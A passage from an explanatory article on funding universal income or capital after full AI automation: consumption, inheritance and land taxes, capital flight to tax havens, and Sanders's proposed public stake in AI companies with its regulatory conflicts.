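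A flat tax on consumption wouldn't discourage saving, because people would pay the same rate whether they spent their money now or in ten years. But it would take only a small share of income from those who save the most. In the earlier example, the richer group spent a tenth of its income and the poorer group spent half. A 20 percent tax on spending would take 2 percent of the richer group's income and 10 percent of the poorer group's. Sharing the revenue equally would help the poorer group, but the richer group's capital would still outgrow everyone else's. A tax with higher rates for big spenders could reduce this gap, but the rich might put off spending, hoping that a later government would lower the rates.

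Taxing large inheritances may do less harm to saving. Trammell and Patel cite research finding that around half of inherited wealth is money that people just happened to have left unspent when they died. They suggest using the tax to top up small inheritances, perhaps with a payment to every newborn child, which would be a simple form of universal basic capital.

Land is the easiest thing to tax, because its owner can't move it abroad and taxing it doesn't reduce how much there is. But a government can't collect more than the land earns, or nobody would want to own it. Natural resources earn 5 percent of income worldwide. In an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of America's, that share would be $1.5 trillion, or about $4,400 per person.

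That is the most such a tax could raise, and collecting all of it would be difficult because officials would have to separate the value of a field from that of its irrigation pipes. Still, that amount is five times what Sanders's fund would pay at 4 percent, and it would grow with the economy as long as land's share of income stayed at 5 percent. A land tax could thus give everyone a decent minimum in a much richer economy, but it would do little about inequality because it would not tax the other 95 percent of income.

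### Why capital can leave

Few people emigrate to avoid income tax, but investors can easily put their next factory in another country. Trammell and Patel think this is probably the main reason governments already tax income from capital less than wages. They expect capital to become more mobile under full automation, because a robot factory wouldn't need to be near skilled workers. It might work at sea or in space, where no country could tax it.

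Capital would also move faster because it would grow faster. Suppose an investor has $100 million in each of two countries and one of them raises its taxes. She leaves her old machines where they are but puts all new investment in the other country. If her capital earns 5 percent a year, she will have twice as much in the lower-tax country as in the other after about eight years. If it earns 30 percent, this will take about a year and a half.

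Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to agree on a common tax on capital. If all of them charged the same rate, moving a factory wouldn't save its owner any tax. But each country would gain by charging a little less than the others.

Large countries can now punish tax havens. In 2010 the United States passed a law that threatened a 30 percent tax on payments to foreign banks that hid American customers' accounts, and Switzerland gave up its bank secrecy. Tax havens are easy to threaten because their small populations keep their economies small. In an automated world, a haven could attract so many machines that its economy outgrew those of the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel see a "tenuous" hope that AI could help countries monitor one another and keep their promises. An agreement would probably be easier to reach before any haven became that powerful.

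Public ownership of shares is less vulnerable to companies leaving the country than a yearly tax is, since the fund would still own half of a company that left. Sanders's bill also treats many AI companies that move their headquarters abroad as American if their old shareholders still own most of them. But it makes an exception for companies with substantial business in their new country, and it can do little about companies that start abroad. An investor who puts $100 million into a new American AI company and expects her stake to be worth $180 million would be left with $90 million after the fund took its half, so she would do better to build the company in another country.

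### When the regulator owns shares

The government would have to regulate companies whose profits it shared. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that this is like giving a referee a stake in the teams. For example, the US government restricts which chips Nvidia may sell abroad. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) points out that these restrictions would affect the value of the government's own shares if it owned part of Nvidia.

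Voters would have a similar conflict of interest. If a safety rule lowered the value of AI companies by 10 percent, each American would lose about $80 a year from Sanders's fund. That may not change many votes, but the same drop in value would if the fund paid most of people's income. Zuckerman suspects that AI companies may welcome a public stake partly because it could protect them from regulation and competition.

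Sanders, by contrast, wants a fund that uses its votes to slow AI companies down when they might harm people. His bill lets the fund's board members put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit. The American Action Forum, a think tank, warns that government officials in the boardroom could slow innovation. Cameron expects investors to pay much less for companies that the government plans to slow down, which would make the fund worth less than $7 trillion from the start. He asks why Congress doesn't regulate AI directly if it wants to slow these companies down.

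One answer is that laws take years to pass, while a board member can object to a dangerous product before it goes on sale. A shareholder can also still vote if the company moves beyond the reach of American law. But a president who gained influence over the commission could use its votes to reward friends or punish critics. The bill tries to prevent this by limiting the president's power to dismiss commissioners and by making commissioners publish how they vote. It would also bar them from owning shares in AI companies, or working for one within five years of leaving the commission.

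Governments can pressure companies without owning them. CBS News reports that the White House was instrumental in the return of Nvidia's chief executive in November, when the government owned no stake in the company. Refusing public ownership therefore wouldn't keep politics out of AI companies, though holding half the votes would give politicians much more control over them.

Universal basic capital would reduce this danger, since no official could cast everyone's votes. Trammell and Patel think spreading power in this way is the main reason to keep private property at all after full automation. If only income mattered, the state could own everything, let AI-run firms compete, and share the proceeds equally.

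### People outside the host countries

Sanders's bill justifies the public's stake on the grounds that AI companies built their models on the knowledge of all humanity. By that reasoning, a novelist in Nigeria has as good a claim as one in Vermont, but the bill would pay only people in the United States. It refers both to "the American people" and to everyone in the country, and leaves Congress to decide whether immigrants would qualify.

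If the fund paid everyone in the world instead, a 4 percent payout would come to about $35 a year per person. That is very little in America, but it could matter to a family of six living on a few dollars a day in a poor country. It's hard to imagine American voters agreeing to give up nearly all of their $820 for this.

Some people abroad would lose, because foreign pension funds and governments own shares in American technology companies and the new shares would halve their stakes. Norway's fund is one of these owners, so part of the money for American families would come from Norwegian public savings.

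A country without AI companies could set up a fund to buy shares in foreign ones. The Windfall Trust, quoted by Financial Express, notes that governments may be torn between this and building up AI at home, since the best investment may be a foreign company. Foreign shares would give a country's people an income from machines in other countries, but only if their government has the money to buy the shares before prices rise. The government would also have to trust the host country not to take half of the shares later.
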